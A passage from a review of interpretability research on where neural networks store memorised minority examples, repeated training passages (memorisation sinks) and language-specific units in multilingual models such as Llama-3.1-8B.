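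But the network had not memorised the minority thoroughly, since it misclassified more than half of the land birds on water in its training set. The dissociation is also only one-way, because none of these removals harmed the majority while sparing the minority.

*FairDropout* (2025) supports the idea of memorisation with a different test on CelebA. For each photograph, the researchers removed the most important units until the network changed its answer. Minority photographs required fewer removals, and removing their units lowered accuracy on the worst-performing group less than removing the units for other photographs. The network may therefore have memorised individual photographs in a few units each, without building a circuit for the minority as a whole. However, the smaller drop in accuracy could also be because fewer units were removed.

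You and colleagues also fine-tuned the network to keep its internal features similar when they masked 0.01% of the units. On Waterbirds, test accuracy for the worst group rose from 64.0%, the best result from ordinary training, to 80.9%. This fits their account, but they note that the method implicitly gives difficult examples more emphasis, which could produce much of the gain without changing where the network stores those examples.

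### Passages repeated many times

Repeating some passages in the training data is a form of imbalance. Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025), in *Memorization Sinks*, tested whether a model stores repeated passages separately. They trained language models on 20,000 short stories that appeared once and 100 that appeared 128 times each, so the repeated stories made up 39% of all the stories the models processed. In a second dataset, they attached strings of random tokens to 100 stories and repeated those stories just as often.

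They used two methods to locate the units responsible for the memorised text, then switched those units off. One method removed the random strings effectively but was much less successful with ordinary stories. The other had limited success with both. With either method, removing ordinary stories harmed the model's performance on new stories more than removing random strings did.

The stories and the random strings were equally frequent, so frequency can't explain why the strings were easier to remove. The likely reason is that a model can use its general knowledge of language to memorise a story but not a random string. This agrees with the teacher-student experiments, in which reuse also depended on how similar the tasks were. The evidence is indirect, though, because a removal method can also fail by missing separate units that exist.

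Ghosal and colleagues also prove, for a simplified linear network, that gradient descent does not lead to the separated solution. Suppose, for example, that a memorised text activates one general feature and one feature of its own, each with strength 1, and that the network must add 1 to its output for this text. The separated solution would give the general feature a weight of 0 and the text's own feature a weight of 1. But because both features are equally active, gradient descent changes both weights equally and, starting from zero, ends with ½ for each. Erasing the memorised text then requires changing the general feature's weight, which also affects the output for other texts.

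The researchers next tried to force separation by updating only certain units on the repeated stories and only the remaining units on the other stories. The model learned more slowly, and switching off the units for repeated stories still harmed its performance on new stories. The two groups of units had adapted to each other during training. Assigning content to particular units is therefore not enough to make a network modular.

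Their own method worked better. It keeps 70% of the feed-forward units active for every text and assigns each text a fixed selection from the remaining pool of units, which are inactive for most other texts. The shared units learn to depend less on the pool because any given unit in it is often inactive. After training, the researchers switched off the whole pool. The loss on the repeated stories rose to about 66% of its level in a model that had never memorised them, while performance on new stories stayed close to that of ordinary training. The method also reduced memorisation in models with 360 million and 1.7 billion weights.

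### Does a language's share of the data determine its number of units?

Most searches for language-specific units use an entropy score much like the one Harrasse and colleagues calculated for features. In these searches, a unit counts as active only if its output is above zero (*Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, 2026).

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) introduces a method that uses the full distribution of a unit's activity in each language. For each pair of languages, the method measures how much the two distributions overlap, from 0 (no common values) to 1 (identical distributions). It then divides the languages into two groups with as little overlap between them as possible. If the overlap is small enough, the method assigns the unit to the smaller group, which may contain one language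 or several. The table compares the number of units each method found in Llama-3.1-8B.

| Language | Entropy method | Overlap method, one language | Overlap method, several languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 61 | 188 | 76 |
| Vietnamese | 442 | 199 | 148 |
| Chinese | 715 | 27 | 376 |
| Japanese | 871 | 247 | 371 |
| Spanish | 619 | 616 | 220 |
| French | 822 | 780 | 198 |
| Indonesian | 1,057 | 915 | 84 |

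The researchers tested the single-language units by replacing their activity with its average in the other languages. This raised the loss by an average of 1.20 in the language concerned and by 0.006 in the others. Equally large changes to random units raised the loss by only 0.013. The model therefore has units that matter much more for one language than for others.

The low count for English comes partly from the entropy method. Altering the 61 English units from that method increased the loss on English by 0.004, while altering the 188 from the overlap method increased it by 1.47. About 70% of those 188 units have a negative average output on English text, so a method that counts only positive outputs tends to miss them. But English still has the fewest units under the overlap method in Llama, SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-4B. *How Does Alignment Enhance LLMs' Multilingual Capabilities?* (2025)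 suggests that nearly all other languages share the units English uses, so those units count as general.

The number of units counted as specific to Chinese depends on which other languages are in the test. Most units that respond distinctively to Chinese also respond distinctively to Japanese, and altering these shared units raised the loss on Chinese by 1.24. Many of them would probably have counted as specific to Chinese if the test had not included Japanese.

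The number of units doesn't rise with a language's share of the data. *Language Arithmetics* (Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues, 2025) reports that only about 5% of Llama-3.1's training data is not in English, yet English has the fewest units. But rarer languages don't reliably have more units either. SmolLM3 officially supports French and Spanish, which have 475 and 425 single-language units. Among the four tested languages it doesn't support, Indonesian has 566, Vietnamese 357, Japanese 235 and Chinese 44.

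Other properties of a language may matter more than its rarity. Gurgurov and colleagues applied the entropy method to 21 languages and found 1,492 units for Tibetan, 781 for Hindi and 681 for Chinese, but fewer than 400 each for Swedish and Danish. They attribute the difference to writing systems. *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis* (2025) reports that units which convert between a language and the model's shared representation are more language-specific when the language is further from English. Tibetan is rare in training text, distant from English and written in its own script, so any of these could explain its high count.

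A model may have units that appear specific to a language without much training data in that language. *A Computational Approach to Language Contact* (2026) examined ParsBERT, a model built for Persian, and found many units specific to Japanese but few or none for English, French, German or Turkish. Some of these units may simply respond to unfamiliar characters.

Both methods also select units by a percentage threshold, so they can't easily show whether a model trained on more balanced data would have fewer language-specific units in total. Researchers could test this by applying one fixed threshold to the models that Harrasse and colleagues trained on different mixtures of five languages.
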